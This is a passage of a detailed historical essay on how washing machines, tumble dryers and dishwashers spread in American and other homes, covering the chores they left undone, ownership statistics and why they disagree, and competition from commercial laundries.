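# How washing machines, dryers and dishwashers spread, and what their history suggests about home robots

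## What do washing machines, dryers and dishwashers do, and what do they leave to people?

Washing machines, tumble dryers and dishwashers clean or dry a batch of clothes or dishes at a time. They spread through American homes over the twentieth century, and through British ones mostly after the Second World War. Each does only part of a chore. A modern washing machine washes, rinses and spins, but people still have to collect and sort the dirty clothes, load the drum, and dry, fold and put away what comes out. They also have to fill and empty the dishwasher.

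Washing machines, dryers and dishwashers are examples of partial automation, in which a machine does some steps of a chore and people do the rest. The steps people still do after a household buys the machine are the chore's remaining steps. Folding laundry is a clear example, since neither washers nor dryers fold clothes.

### Laundry around 1900

Laundry has about ten steps: gathering the clothes, sorting them, carrying and heating water, washing, rinsing, wringing, drying, ironing, folding and putting away. At the start of the twentieth century, most households did all ten by hand or paid someone who did. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005), an economics paper on the effects of home appliances, reports that 98 percent of American households in 1900 washed on a scrubboard, a ridged board that cost 12 cents.

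The first burden of doing laundry was getting the water. Only 24 percent of American houses had running water in 1890, so most women fetched it from a pump, well or stream and heated it on a wood or coal stove. Washing, boiling and rinsing one load took about 50 gallons, or a little over 400 pounds, of water, according to *Housework in Late 19th Century America*, a teaching page from the University of Houston's Digital History. The same page cites an 1886 calculation that a typical North Carolina housewife made eight to ten trips a day for water and walked 148 miles a year doing so. That total includes trips for cooking and cleaning water. It works out to 200 to 270 feet a trip, which is plausible for a well across the yard.

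The housewife began the laundry on Sunday evening by putting the clothes to soak. On Monday she scrubbed them with lye soap, which irritated her hands, then boiled them in a vat and stirred them with a pole. In *Laundry Manual*, a handbook by two teachers of domestic science, Balderston and Limerick (1913) told readers to scrub each piece on both sides, rinse it, boil it briskly for five minutes, rinse it in cold water and then dip it in bluing, a weak indigo dye that made yellowed cotton look white. Some pieces then went into starch.

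Between baths, people twisted the water out of the clothes by hand or, from about 1860, used a wringer. Bungalow Club's *An Arduous Task* describes the wringer as a pair of rollers under spring tension that squeezed out the water as the user fed in one piece at a time.

There was more work to do once the clothes had dried on the line. In Balderston and Limerick's instructions, the laundress took them in, folded them, sprinkled them with water, rolled them tightly and left them for an hour or overnight, because damp cloth irons more easily. She used irons that weighed four to eight pounds and heated them on the stove. Adding fresh coal cooled the irons, so she did the handkerchiefs then. She aired the ironed clothes on a rack, folded them again and carried them upstairs. The two teachers were describing how laundry should be done, and many households must have skipped the bluing, but the Houston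 account gives the same order of work.

### Dishes by hand

Dishes make a shorter list: clear the table, scrape the plates, wash, dry, put away. With a dishwasher, people also load and unload.

In a 1912 article, Christine Frederick, household editor of the *Ladies' Home Journal* and a campaigner for factory-style efficiency at home, studied her own dishwashing (reprinted by History Matters as *Mrs. Frederick Teaches Women How to Wash the Dishes*). A usual dinner left her with 48 pieces of china, 22 of silver and ten pots and utensils, which took 45 minutes to scrape, wash and dry. She divided the job into three operations (scraping and stacking, washing, and drying and putting away) and looked for wasted motion in each. She moved her drainboard to the left of the sink so that her arms no longer crossed, raised the dishpan four inches, and poured scalding water over the china so that it dried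 without wiping. The job then took 30 minutes.

The evidence is one woman timing herself, and she made her living from such advice. Still, her method used no machine. A 50-cent wire drainer did away with most of the wiping, so the alternatives to a dishwasher's drying cycle include a rack on the counter as well as a towel.

### How each machine works

Hand-powered washers came before electric ones. Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, in *The household equipment revolution*, quote Frederick's memory of washing her children's rompers around 1910 in a machine she worked by plunging a lever up and down. The electric wringer washer, which American firms sold in large numbers from the 1920s, used a motor instead to power the tub and the wringer mounted above it.

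Soap broke up the skin grease that holds dirt in cloth, and the washer's motor kept water moving through the fibers to carry the dirt away. In the Thor washer, a perforated cylinder full of clothes turned inside a tub of hot suds. Bars along the inside of the cylinder lifted the clothes and let them drop back into the water, and the cylinder reversed after every eight turns. Other brands swished the clothes back and forth with a finned agitator.

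In 1922, Thor's manufacturer paid Frederick to write a pamphlet, which History Matters reprints as *The "One Best Way" to Wash*, and it describes what the housewife did while the machine ran. The routine has fifteen steps. While the first load washed for about fifteen minutes, she wrung the remaining clothes out of the soaking tub, drained and refilled the rinse tubs, and mixed the bluing. She then fed the clean clothes through the wringer into the rinse water, spreading each piece so that the rollers wore evenly and loosening the rollers for bedspreads and blankets. While later loads ran, she made starch and put up the clotheslines. An average family had three loads of whites, then flannels, then coloreds. A colored shirt went through the wringer at least three times, after soaking, washing and rinsing. The pamphlet was an advertisement, so Frederick had no motive to exaggerate the work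 the machine left to the housewife.

A wringer washer needs a person beside it while it runs, because someone has to put every item through the rollers between one part of the cycle and the next. Scott (2020), in *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*, treats this as the machine's chief weakness. The washer removed most of the drudgery of washing but much less of the time it took.

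The automatic washer did away with the wringer and could run unattended once the owner had loaded and set it. Bendix, an aviation company, brought out the first one in 1937. An automatic fills itself from the household's pipes, turns the clothes in suds, drains, fills again to rinse, and then spins the drum fast enough to throw the water out through its holes. In older models, a small motor turned a shaft fitted with cams, and each cam tripped a switch at the right moment, for instance to start a pump.

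Surviving Bendix washing machines have few controls. The Henry Ford's museum record *Bendix Washing Machine, 1947* lists a dial marked soak, wash, rinse and dry, and a capacity of nine pounds of clothes. "Dry" meant spun, and the clothes came out damp. A 1951 Bendix at Museums Victoria in Australia has knobs for the amount of water, its temperature and the washing time, with a hatch on top for powder. Advertisers told Australian newspaper readers in 1954 that the Bendix "takes the entire business of washing completely out of your hands". That was close to true of washing itself, but people still had to hang the clothes out, iron them and put them away.

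Piped water and a water heater, rather than the washer alone, ended the carrying of water. Frederick's pamphlet still included instructions for heating water in a boiler on the stove for women who had neither.

A tumble dryer does the job of a clothesline in any weather and runs unattended. According to Penn State's course page *6.6 Clothes Dryers*, a burner or electric element heats air, a motor slowly turns the drum so that the air reaches every surface, and a vent carries the damp air outdoors. Most of the energy goes into heating the air. People still move the wet load from the washer, unless they own a combined washer-dryer, a type Bendix introduced in 1953. They also clean the lint filter after each load, and they get better results if they dry towels separately from light synthetics. A cool-down cycle leaves fewer wrinkles, which saves some ironing.

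A dishwasher cleans dishes with jets of water instead of scrubbing them as a person would. Works in Progress' *Washer woman* (2025), a magazine history, describes earlier nineteenth-century designs in which the user cranked paddles that splashed water at a rack of dishes. One of them, from 1863, had a side compartment for sponging plates one at a time, presumably because splashing was not enough. Josephine Cochrane later built the first commercially successful dishwasher, which used pressurized jets and had separate supplies of soapy and clean water.

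The modern cycle follows the same plan. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, the machine heats the incoming hot water further, sprays it over the dishes with detergent, drains, rinses with clean hot water, and dries the dishes with air or an electric element. HowStuffWorks' *How Dishwashers Work* calls the dishwasher a robot and lists the owner's tasks as loading the dishes, adding detergent, choosing a cycle and switching the machine on.

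Loading a dishwasher takes some care, because its jets clean only what they can reach. Penn State's *6.7 Dishwashers* advises putting large items at the sides or back, clear of the spray arms, and turning dirty surfaces toward the water. Plates need scraping but not rinsing, though many people still rinse them by hand when the machine would do it for them.

### Which steps went to which machine

In the table, "person beside" means that someone has to be there while the machine is running. "Person before" and "person later" mark steps that people do when it suits them, before the machine starts or after it stops.

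| Step | Wringer washer | Automatic washer | Automatic washer and tumble dryer | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather clothes | Person before | Person before | Person before | – |
| Sort clothes | Person before | Person before | Person before | – |
| Carry and heat water | Person beside, unless piped | Machine, with piped hot water | Machine, with piped hot water | – |
| Wash clothes | Machine | Machine | Machine | – |
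| Rinse clothes | Person beside | Machine | Machine | – |
| Wring clothes | Person beside, feeding powered rollers | Machine, by spinning | Machine, by spinning | – |
| Dry clothes | Person later | Person later | Machine | – |
| Iron | Person later | Person later | Person later | – |
| Fold | Person later | Person later | Person later | – |
| Put clothes away | Person later | Person later | Person later | – |
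| Clear the table | – | – | – | Person before |
| Scrape plates | – | – | – | Person before |
| Load | – | – | – | Person before |
| Wash dishes | – | – | – | Machine |
| Dry dishes | – | – | – | Machine |
| Unload | – | – | – | Person later |
| Put dishes away | – | – | – | Person later |

An automatic washer and a dryer together cover five of the ten laundry steps, and a dishwasher covers two of the seven dishwashing steps. These counts are a poor guide to labor saved, because scrubbing a week's sheets counts as one step and so does putting napkins in a drawer. It also matters when a person has to be present. Someone with an automatic washer can fold the clothes that evening or three days later, whereas someone with a wringer washer had to rinse and wring one load before putting in the next.

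### Owning a machine and using it

Adoption means that a household comes to own a machine. Greenwood and colleagues measure it as the share of households with the appliance, and they treat appliances as "lumpy", meaning that a family buys a whole washing machine or none. Use means running a machine regularly. A family that takes its clothes to a coin-operated launderette uses an automatic washer without having adopted one, while a family that keeps a dishwasher only as a drying rack has adopted it but does not run it.

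A diffusion curve plots the share of households that own a machine each year. In the standard account, which Scott summarizes, the curve is S-shaped. A few people buy early, then ownership climbs steeply as people see the machine in other homes and a luxury turns into a necessity, and finally the curve flattens. American refrigerators are an example of the steep climb. About 1 percent of homes with electricity had one in 1925, and by 1940 refrigerators had overtaken washing machines.

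Saturation is the level at which the share of households that own a machine stops rising. Refrigerators reached it in the United States when every home had one, which Adamopoulou and colleagues date to 1978. Ownership of other machines levels off while many households still don't have one.

Washers, dryers and dishwashers all left work to people, and households adopted them at very different speeds. Does the work a machine leaves undone slow its spread?

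## How quickly did the three machines spread?

In the United States, the washing machine took roughly 20 to 25 years to go from a tenth of households to half. The tumble dryer took about 17 years and the dishwasher about 35. Washers and dryers are now in about 85 percent of American homes, and washer ownership has almost stopped rising. Dishwashers are in 75 percent, and their ownership is still rising.

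### The American record

Nobody counted all three machines in the same way for the whole century, so the American figures have to be pieced together from different sources. Most of the early ones are electrical trade magazines' estimates of how many homes had each appliance. According to *technology and the gender gap*, a 2014 econlife blog post, 8 percent of families owned a washer in 1920. *Electricity In Your Home*, a newspaper article on the appliance business, covers the end of 1931, and Scott took the figures for 1925 and 1940 from a trade weekly.

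The figures for 1953 and 1971 come from a weaker source. pauluk (2004), a member of an electricians' forum, copied them from a thirty-year-old book about the United States. They are still useful because they cover all three machines in both years. The 1959 washer figure comes from a ten-country comparison in *Labor-saving durables, women’s labor-force participation, and government macroeconomic policy* (Scott and Pavlisa, 2025).

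From 1978 the federal government asked households directly which appliances they had, through the Energy Information Administration's (EIA) Residential Energy Consumption Survey. EIA released preliminary tables from the 2024 round in March 2026. EIA's *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001* covers earlier rounds, and *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel* covers 1978 to 2005. Both list electric and gas dryers separately, so the dryer figures below for 1980 to 2005 add the two types together.

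| Year | Washer (%) | Dryer (%) | Dishwasher (%) | Share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 8 | – | – | Families | econlife |
| 1925 | 24 | – | – | Homes with electricity | Scott |
| 1931 | 41 | – | – | Homes with electricity | *Electricity In Your Home* |
| 1940 | Over 60 | – | – | Homes with electricity | Scott |
| 1953 | 76 | 4 | 3 | Homes | pauluk |
| 1959 | 93 | – | – | Not stated | Scott and Pavlisa |
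| 1971 | 92 | 45 | 27 | Homes | pauluk |
| 1980 | 74 | 61 | 37 | Households | EIA |
| 1990 | 76 | 69 | 45 | Households | EIA |
| 2001 | 79 | 74 | 53 | Households | EIA |
| 2005 | 83 | 79 | 58 | Households | *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel* |
| 2024 | 85 | 84 | 75 | Occupied primary homes | EIA |

The washer probably reached 10 percent of all American homes in about 1921, and half of them sometime between 1940 and 1947. By 1940, more than 60 percent of homes with electricity had a washer, but many homes still had no electricity. In 1947, a survey for the laundry trade found that 61 percent of urban families had one. Factories made few washers during the war, which took up part of that period.

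Between the wars, the share of homes with electricity that had a washer grew at a fairly constant rate. Scott points out that this differs from the usual S-shaped curve. Washer ownership did not climb steeply as refrigerator ownership did, partly because early washers still took so much of their owners' time.

Dryers and dishwashers were in similar shares of homes in 1953, at 3.6 and 3.0 percent, but their ownership rates then diverged. The date when dryers passed 10 percent can be estimated from energy use. *The Residential Demand for Energy* (Verleger and Iascone, 1977) tabulates estimates of the energy Americans used to dry clothes, which rose 2.7 times between 1960 and 1970, while the number of homes grew by a fifth. If the average dryer used about as much energy in both years, a little under 20 percent of homes had one in 1960, and dryers passed 10 percent in about 1957. They passed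 50 percent in about 1974, as ownership rose from 45 percent in 1971 to 59 percent in a 1978 federal survey.

There is no such check for dishwashers. Ownership passed 10 percent in 1958 if it rose in a straight line between 1953 and 1971, or in 1963 if it grew by a constant percentage each year. It reached 50 percent in 1997, so the rise from 10 to 50 percent took between 34 and 39 years. Ownership of all three machines barely changed from 1978 to 1984.

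Washer ownership rose only two percentage points between 2005 and 2024, which looks like saturation. Dryer ownership rose five points and has nearly caught up, with dryers in 111 million homes and washers in 113 million. Dishwasher ownership rose 17 points. Dishwashers are in 93 percent of homes built since 2020 but only 57 percent of those built before 1950, so their share should keep rising as new homes replace old ones.

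### Why the figures disagree

Washer ownership appears to fall from 92 percent in 1971 to 74 percent in 1980 because the two figures come from different sources, which counted different things.

Ownership percentages differ partly because they refer to different groups of homes. The trade press usually gave ownership as a share of homes with electricity, since only those homes could use an electric appliance. At the end of 1931, according to *Electricity In Your Home*, 20.3 million homes had electricity, or 70 percent of all homes, which implies a total of 29 million. Washers were in 40.8 percent of the homes with electricity, or 8.3 million homes, which is 29 percent of all homes.

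So in the same year, the same machines were in 41 percent of homes with electricity but 29 percent of all homes. Washers were in more than half of homes with electricity by about 1936, several years before they reached half of all homes.

A percentage can also hide growth when the number of homes it is based on is rising. In 1920, 35 percent of families had electric lighting and 8 percent had a washer, so at most 23 percent of families with electricity had an electric washer. By 1925 the share was 24 percent. The number of homes with electricity was rising quickly, so washers had to reach a good share of the new ones to keep the percentage steady.

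By the 1970s nearly every home had electricity, so the denominator cannot explain the drop from 92 to 74 percent. A likelier culprit is the way the trade press made its estimates. It knew how many machines manufacturers sold each year, but to know how many were still in people's homes it also needed to know how many owners had scrapped. Verleger and Iascone describe how two economists, Fisher and Kaysen, handled this in the early 1960s:

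scrappage = sales − (machines in use this year − machines in use last year)

The formula gives scrappage only if the number of machines in use is already known. Estimating ownership from sales requires a guess at scrappage, and if that guess is too low, the ownership estimate will be too high.

There are signs of this as early as the 1920s. A trade estimate that Scott quotes has 5.7 million homes using electric washers in January 1929, and the 1931 figures imply 8.3 million at the end of 1931, a gain of 2.6 million. Manufacturers sold 956,000 washers in 1929 and 812,000 in 1931, so they probably sold about 2.6 million over the three years. If both estimates are right, almost every buyer was a first-time owner and almost no one scrapped a machine.

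The 1971 figure is almost certainly too high, and the 93 percent for 1959 probably is as well. The 1971 figure implies that about 58 million homes had a washer, but federal surveyors found about 57 million in 1978, when the country had some 13 million more households than in 1970.

Verleger and Iascone adjusted the trade's yearly estimates for each state to match the housing censuses of 1960 and 1970. The gaps were sometimes large. In 1960, the trade estimated that 57 percent of homes in Alaska had electric water heaters, while the census figure was 28 percent.

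The census data also have limits. The Census Bureau's *1960 Census of Housing* counted washers and dryers, but its equipment list doesn't include dishwashers, and its figures come from samples. IPUMS's *Clothes washing machine*, a guide to the census records, says that only 20 percent of cases answered the washer question, which was about a machine in the housing unit itself.

Under that wording, a family that uses a washer in the basement of its apartment building counts as having no washer. The EIA uses the same rule, so the 19.5 million American homes without a washer in 2024 include many whose residents use a shared laundry room. Britain's Family Expenditure Survey, which asked about appliances every year from 1969, had a looser rule. It counted a household as owning a washer if it had continuous access to one, such as a machine the landlord provided.

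Combining these sources into one long series mixes their definitions. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), the basis of a widely seen chart, uses Census Bureau data for washers, dryers and dishwashers from 1992 to 2011. For earlier years it uses the series compiled by Greenwood and colleagues, which draws on a different source for each appliance. A bend in the curve where two sources meet may therefore reflect a change in definition rather than in what households bought.

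The chart's title also refers to households "using" a technology, although most such figures measure ownership. The difference is small for washers and dryers, since only 1 or 2 percent of owners in 2024 did no loads in a typical week. But while 75 percent of American homes own a dishwasher, only 61 percent run one at least once a week, because 19.2 million of the 99.5 million homes that have one don't use it in a typical week.

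### Housework machines and entertainment machines

These speeds look slow compared with those of radio and television. In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, Bowden and Offer (1994) compared annual ownership of time-saving appliances, which shorten housework, and time-using ones, which fill leisure, in the United States and in England and Wales. They found that the time-saving appliances spread more slowly.

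In England and Wales in 1959, 70.5 percent of homes had vacuum cleaners, 29.3 percent had washers and 14.6 percent had refrigerators. Scott and Pavlisa compare these with American figures of 73, 93 and 98 percent. Vacuum cleaners, the cheapest of the three, were about as common in British homes as in American ones, so the British had no general dislike of electric housework machines.

Televisions spread far faster than dishwashers, though the dishwasher was several decades older. According to the table that pauluk copied, nearly 47 percent of American homes had a television in 1953, while 3 percent had a dishwasher. By 1971, 99 percent had a television and 27 percent had a dishwasher.

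Bowden and Offer attribute the gap to who benefited from each product and how quickly it improved. The whole family enjoyed a television, while a washing machine mostly helped the housewife. Entertainment machines also gained more from technical innovation, so the cost of what they call "electronic arousal" kept falling, and families with money for appliances put these machines first. Scott and Pavlisa add that people tend to value an hour of entertainment more than an hour of work saved, and that a husband who earned the family's money might put his own entertainment ahead of reducing his wife's housework.

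Some British survey data from 1953 fit the argument about who benefits. Scott and Pavlisa found that an extra £10 of a wife's earnings raised the chance of owning a washer by 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for an extra £10 of her husband's. But when they measured the wife's bargaining power directly, as her earnings divided by his, they found no significant effect. Missing income data had reduced their sample, so this test was weak.

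The microwave oven doesn't fit the theory well. It saves time on cooking, yet the share of American households that owned one rose from 8 percent in 1978 to 61 percent in 1987, and took only about seven years to go from 10 percent to 50. Its quality-adjusted price had fallen 60 percent by 1980, according to Adamopoulou and colleagues. That agrees with the innovation and cost part of Bowden and Offer's explanation, and suggests that a housework machine can spread about as fast as an entertainment machine when its price falls quickly. A microwave also needs no pipes and fits on a counter.

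The same thing seems to have happened in Ireland. Another member of pauluk's forum posted ownership figures from an Irish media website for 1987 and 1999–2000. The share of households with a video player rose from 17 to 85 percent and the share with a microwave from 6 to 72 percent, while dishwasher ownership rose from 8 to 32 percent and dryer ownership from 22 to 42 percent.

### Other countries

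Americans bought refrigerators and washers in large numbers before most of the world did, but other countries did not simply buy appliances in the same order later. Scott and Pavlisa's 1959 figures show how much the order varied. Income is output per person in 1960, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Country | Washer (%) | Refrigerator (%) | Income per person ($) |
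|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 98 | 11,193 |
| Switzerland | 55 | 50 | 11,707 |
| Belgium | 55 | – | 6,779 |
| Australia | 39 | 75 | 8,539 |
| England and Wales | 29 | 15 | 8,571 (whole UK) |
| Finland | 25 | 14 | 6,051 |
| France | 19 | 18 | 7,049 |
| Japan | 17 | 3 | 3,879 |
| Denmark | 9 | 23 | 8,477 |
| Italy | 5 | 14 | 5,531 |

Australians and Italians bought refrigerators before washers, while the Japanese and the Finns did the reverse. Income explains little of the ranking among the countries below the United States. Belgians were about a fifth poorer than the British but almost twice as likely to own a washer. Denmark's 9 percent is low partly because it leaves out the communal washing facilities that urban apartment buildings there usually had.

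Washing machines spread late in Britain, but then quickly. In the 1953 survey, about 10 percent of respondents' income units (people who pooled their money) had a washer, and by 1959 the figure for England and Wales was 29 percent. The United States had reached that share of all homes in 1931, 28 years earlier. But British ownership was rising by about three percentage points a year, compared with roughly two in the United States between the wars. At the British pace, half of homes would have had a washer by about 1966, 13 years after ownership passed a tenth. Scott and Pavlisa blame high sales taxes and credit restrictions for much of the delay.

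British families without a washer often used a launderette. Britain had 12,500 launderettes at their peak in the early 1980s and 3,000 by 2010, which suggests that most of this washing had moved into the home.

In China, city households adopted washers well before rural ones. Follett (2017), a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports in the opinion piece *How Capitalism is Setting Washerwomen Free* that urban households had fewer than 10 machines per 100 in 1981 and 97 in 2011. Rural households had fewer than 5 per 100 in 1985 and 63 in 2011. Some rural families could not afford a washer, and others had no electricity. The figures count machines, so households with two make ownership look slightly higher than it is. Even so, urban China has probably passed the level at which American ownership flattened out. Ireland had passed it by 2000, when 93 percent of households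 had a washer.

Among middle-income countries, Mexico had washers in 64 percent of households in 2005 and Brazil in 36 percent, according to Adamopoulou and colleagues. In India, 11 percent of households had one in 2016, according to Follett, although ownership had passed 20 percent in the largest cities. Follett also cites a worldwide estimate of 47 percent for 2010.

The ranking of regions within one country can also reverse. In 1947 only 36 percent of urban families in the American South had a washer, compared with 76 percent in the Midwest, because many white Southern families paid Black laundresses to do the work. In 2001 the EIA found washers in 87 percent of households in the group of Southern states that includes Alabama and Mississippi, but in 75 percent of households in New England, down from 82 percent in 1980.

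## Did having to stand over the machine slow the early washing machine?

Having to stand over the machine probably slowed the washer's spread among families who could afford to send their washing out, but it put off other families much less. By 1940 more than 60 percent of American homes with electricity had a washer, and nearly all of those washers needed someone beside them. In Canada, almost three-quarters of homes still had such machines in 1960.

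Scott, a business historian at the University of Reading, argues that having to tend the early washing machine slowed its spread. American housewives disliked laundry more than any other chore, so it was the one they most wanted to hand over to a machine or another person. The wringer washer removed most of the drudgery but saved much less of the time, while a commercial laundry took over nearly the whole chore. Families with money therefore had little reason to buy a washer, and the most likely buyers were families who washed by hand and had less to spend. In Scott's account, the washer could beat the commercial laundry only once it ran unattended and most people could afford it, which happened in the 1950s.

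### Sending the washing out

The washer's main rival was the power laundry, a commercial plant that collected a household's clothes, washed them by machine and returned them. Power laundries mostly served white-collar families in the larger cities, along with single people who could not spare a day for washing. They sold several grades of service. The cheaper "damp wash" came back wet for the household to dry and iron. The fullest service left a family with two of the ten steps, gathering the clothes and putting them away. Laundries advertised "a three minute washday".

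By one estimate, households spent $700 million on power laundries in 1928, up from $236 million in 1919. If the average family spent $80 a year, about nine million families used power laundries in 1928, while 5.7 million homes had an electric washer at the start of 1929.

The figure of nine million looks too high. Scott also gives the laundries' total receipts for 1929 as $526 million, from households and businesses together. Households provided only about 60 percent of the trade, or about $316 million, which is equivalent to four million families spending $80 each. The laundries could still have had nine million household customers if the average family spent only $35 a year, but many of those families would then have been buying the damp wash or sending out just the sheets, and doing the rest of the laundry themselves. So the power laundries may have had fewer household customers than there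 were homes with washers.

The table sets laundry receipts, without dry cleaning, beside washer sales. The last column divides the value of washer sales by the number sold.

| Year | Laundry receipts ($ million) | Washer sales ($ million) | Washers sold (thousands) | Dollars per washer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 360 | 104 | 726 | 143 |
| 1929 | 526 | 108 | 956 | 113 |
| 1931 | 445 | 69 | 812 | 85 |
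| 1933 | 279 | 60 | 967 | 62 |
| 1935 | 343 | 80 | 1,229 | 65 |
| 1939 | 409 | 101 | 1,433 | 70 |
| 1940 | 432 | 113 | 1,553 | 73 |
| 1941 | 490 | 159 | 2,014 | 79 |

Scott points out that laundries took in 20 percent more in 1940 than in 1925, while washer sales in dollars rose only 9 percent. But the average price of a washer had halved, so the number sold had more than doubled. Yearly sales are also a poor measure of how much washing was done by laundries and how much by home washers, because a family paid the laundry every week but bought a washer once in many years.

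The Depression years are better evidence for Scott's argument. Commercial laundries' receipts fell 47 percent between 1929 and 1933, yet Americans bought slightly more washers in 1933 than in 1929. In 1932 the secretary of the washer manufacturers' association said that "an entirely new class" of more affluent households had started buying washers because they had to watch every expense. These families had preferred commercial laundries and switched to wringer washers to save money.

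Washing machine sellers and commercial laundries competed hard for customers. Washer salesmen claimed that laundries wore clothes out twice as fast as washing at home, and laundry salesmen warned of hands caught in wringers and occasional electrocutions. In 1925 the laundry owners began a four-year advertising campaign with a budget of $4 million, which they raised to $6 million the next year. The two trade associations agreed to a truce in 1927 and another in 1933, but both broke down.

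### Refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and income

Price doesn't explain why washers spread so slowly. Refrigerators started far behind washers but had overtaken them by 1940, even though the average refrigerator still cost more than twice as much as the average washer and cost more to run.

A refrigerator works with nobody beside it, so the comparison suits Scott's argument, but the two machines also differed in other ways that could account for some of the gap. A refrigerator replaced the icebox without changing anyone's routine, whereas a family that used a laundry had to bring the work back into the house. The ice companies were slow to defend their trade. Refrigerator makers spent heavily on improving their product, and washer makers did not.

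A more useful federal survey, from 1935–36, recorded which appliances families owned at different incomes in 31 cities, excluding families on relief. In large Southern cities, 16 percent of families with $750 to $1,000 a year had a refrigerator, compared with 68 percent of those with $5,000 to $7,500. For vacuum cleaners, the shares were 8 and 83 percent. Washer ownership rose much less with income, both in the South and in the rest of the country. Many well-off families didn't buy a washer, though they could easily have afforded one.

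The need for an attendant may not explain the washer's slow spread by itself, because a vacuum cleaner also needs a person the whole time it runs, and the rich bought it anyway. Servants may have pushed many of those vacuum cleaners, but they could have run washers too. However, no firm would collect a family's carpets each week and bring them back clean, as laundries did with clothes. Needing an attendant seems to have hurt the washer mainly because families could send their washing out instead.

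In Britain, income mattered more. Scott and Pavlisa found it was the strongest influence on washer ownership in 1953, when 17 percent of non-manual workers' income units had a washer, compared with 9 percent of manual workers'. Well-off British families were more likely to own a washer even though they also used laundries. Cost may be the reason. In early 1951 the average electric washer cost £44, more than five weeks' wages for a male manual worker, so many families who washed by hand could not buy one even if they wanted to.

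### Selling washers at the door

Manufacturers had to push washers on the public. *Electrical Merchandising*, a magazine for appliance dealers, said in 1930 that a washer had "no luxury appeal, and no entertainment value". A family that wanted one could put off buying it and send the clothes out in the meantime. The industry responded by sending salesmen door to door, which the magazine called "forced selling".

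The sales manager of the Easy Washing Machine Company said in 1927 that 70 to 75 percent of its sales came from house-to-house selling. Maytag, the largest manufacturer, had about 6,800 door-to-door salesmen that year. They offered to do a family's wash free at home and used the demonstration to learn the housewife's objections. Maytag estimated that for every six demonstrations, three families kept the washer for a while to think it over, and one of them bought it. The salesman did the whole wash himself, so the housewife could watch the machine at work without spending the morning at the wringer.

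Most buyers paid in installments, which made a washer affordable week by week but also risky. A family short of money could cancel its laundry service, but if it stopped paying for a washer, it could lose both the machine and the payments it had already made.

Door-to-door selling was expensive. The salesman's commission was 10 to 15 percent of the list price, and retailers needed large margins to cover the other costs. In 1937 an executive at Sears, the mail-order and store chain, said it could sell its washer for $89.50 while a leading manufacturer's equivalent cost $155, mainly because Sears took a smaller margin. High selling costs made washers too expensive for the poorer families who washed by hand and had the most to gain from them.

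A 1940 trade article ranked women without washers by how hard they were to sell to. The easiest were those who washed by hand. Among women who sent their washing out, it estimated that about a quarter would not do it themselves even with a machine. The rest were good prospects, because a laundry bill of $1 a week would roughly cover the installments on a washer. The article was advice to salesmen, not a survey, and appliance dealers had reason to be optimistic. If it was even roughly right, though, most laundry customers would have accepted a wringer washer by then to save money, which suggests that having to stand over the machine was a firm barrier only for a minority.

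### Laundresses in the South, small kitchens in New England

Southerners resisted the washer most. Even many working-class white families there could afford a Black laundress, because employers shut Black women out of most other paid work, which kept their wages low. Many white women also thought heavy washing beneath them, an attitude that went back to slavery. Maytag opened a branch office in Atlanta in 1925 and closed it in 1930 because it sold too few machines. A woman who demonstrated appliances in the South reported in 1932 that white women didn't care about washers and that Black women couldn't afford them.

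Some dealers used racism to sell washers. A shop in Birmingham, Alabama, told white housewives that Black laundresses were unsanitary, and this pitch reportedly sold 187 washers in June 1928. Seven years later, another Birmingham dealer described asking customers how they felt about their clothes spending two or three days in a Black woman's house. The trade press reported both pitches approvingly.

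The 1947 survey for the laundry trade found fewer washers in the regions where more families used power laundries:

| Region | Urban families using a power laundry (%) | Urban families with a washer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| South | 48 | 36 |
| East | 43 | 59 |
| Midwest | 24 | 76 |

In the South the two shares add up to 84 percent, so at least 16 percent of urban families there neither had a washer nor used a power laundry. They must have washed by hand or paid a laundress.

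New England families also bought few washers, though they employed no more servants than the national average. Scott suggests their homes were too small. In 1935–36, among New England families with incomes of $3,000 to $3,500 a year, 8 percent had a washer in metropolitan cities, 37 percent in large cities, 54 percent in medium-sized ones and 64 percent in small ones. Since these families had similar incomes, the differences probably reflect housing or the choice of laundries nearby.

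With a wringer washer, people had to do the rinsing themselves, which took space as well as time. The washing tub itself was sometimes not much bigger than a modern machine, but the rinse tubs beside it could triple the space needed. That much room was hard to find in an apartment without a basement or a large kitchen.

### The automatic arrives late

Washer manufacturers had little to do with the automatic washer, which freed people from standing over the machine. Maytag controlled the main patents on the swinging wringer, and the firms it licensed made 85 percent of the powered washers sold in 1922. It defended those patents in court until 1939, when the Supreme Court ruled one of its claims invalid. Its Model 80 series, launched in 1922, changed little before the Second World War. By 1934, according to a trade article, washers of different brands were almost identical. Two young inventors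 developed an automatic washer in 1935 but had to go outside the industry, to Bendix Aviation, for money.

The Bendix automatic of 1937 was very expensive, and the war soon interrupted production. *Pre-war automatics*, a post on a collectors' forum, puts automatics in fewer than 2 percent of American homes in 1941. The source is weak, but the figure fits with how new and expensive the machines were.

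Rivals arrived after the war. Another thread on the forum, *The History of the Introduction of the Automatics thru Newspapers*, lists the earliest advertisement its members found for each brand. One firm, Blackstone, had advertised an automatic in 1940. General Electric, Sears and Frigidaire followed between May and July 1947, Whirlpool in 1948 and Maytag in May 1949, twelve years after Bendix. Around 1948, Time magazine reported that Bendix was cutting its prices by 7 percent to hold off about twenty competitors, the first postwar cut by a major producer of automatics. According to Time's *Fight for Appliances*, the parent company was selling Bendix's appliance business by about 1956, and its chairman blamed excess capacity and "rampant price-cutting".

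Once several firms were selling automatic washers, American buyers switched to them within a few years. American factories made more automatics than wringer washers from 1951, and automatics were 75 percent of sales in 1959, according to *What Makes Washday Less Blue?* (Parr, 1997), a history of how Canadians chose their washers. Wringer washers did not disappear, and *Modern Home Laundry Equipment* (Taube, 1960), a talk on choosing a washer, still began with them. But the quick switch to a more expensive machine is good evidence that people disliked having to stand over the washer.

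### Did ownership take off in the 1950s?

People can prefer an automatic and still buy a wringer washer while they wait for one. If having to stand over the machine held back ownership, many households that had no washer should have bought one when the automatic arrived.

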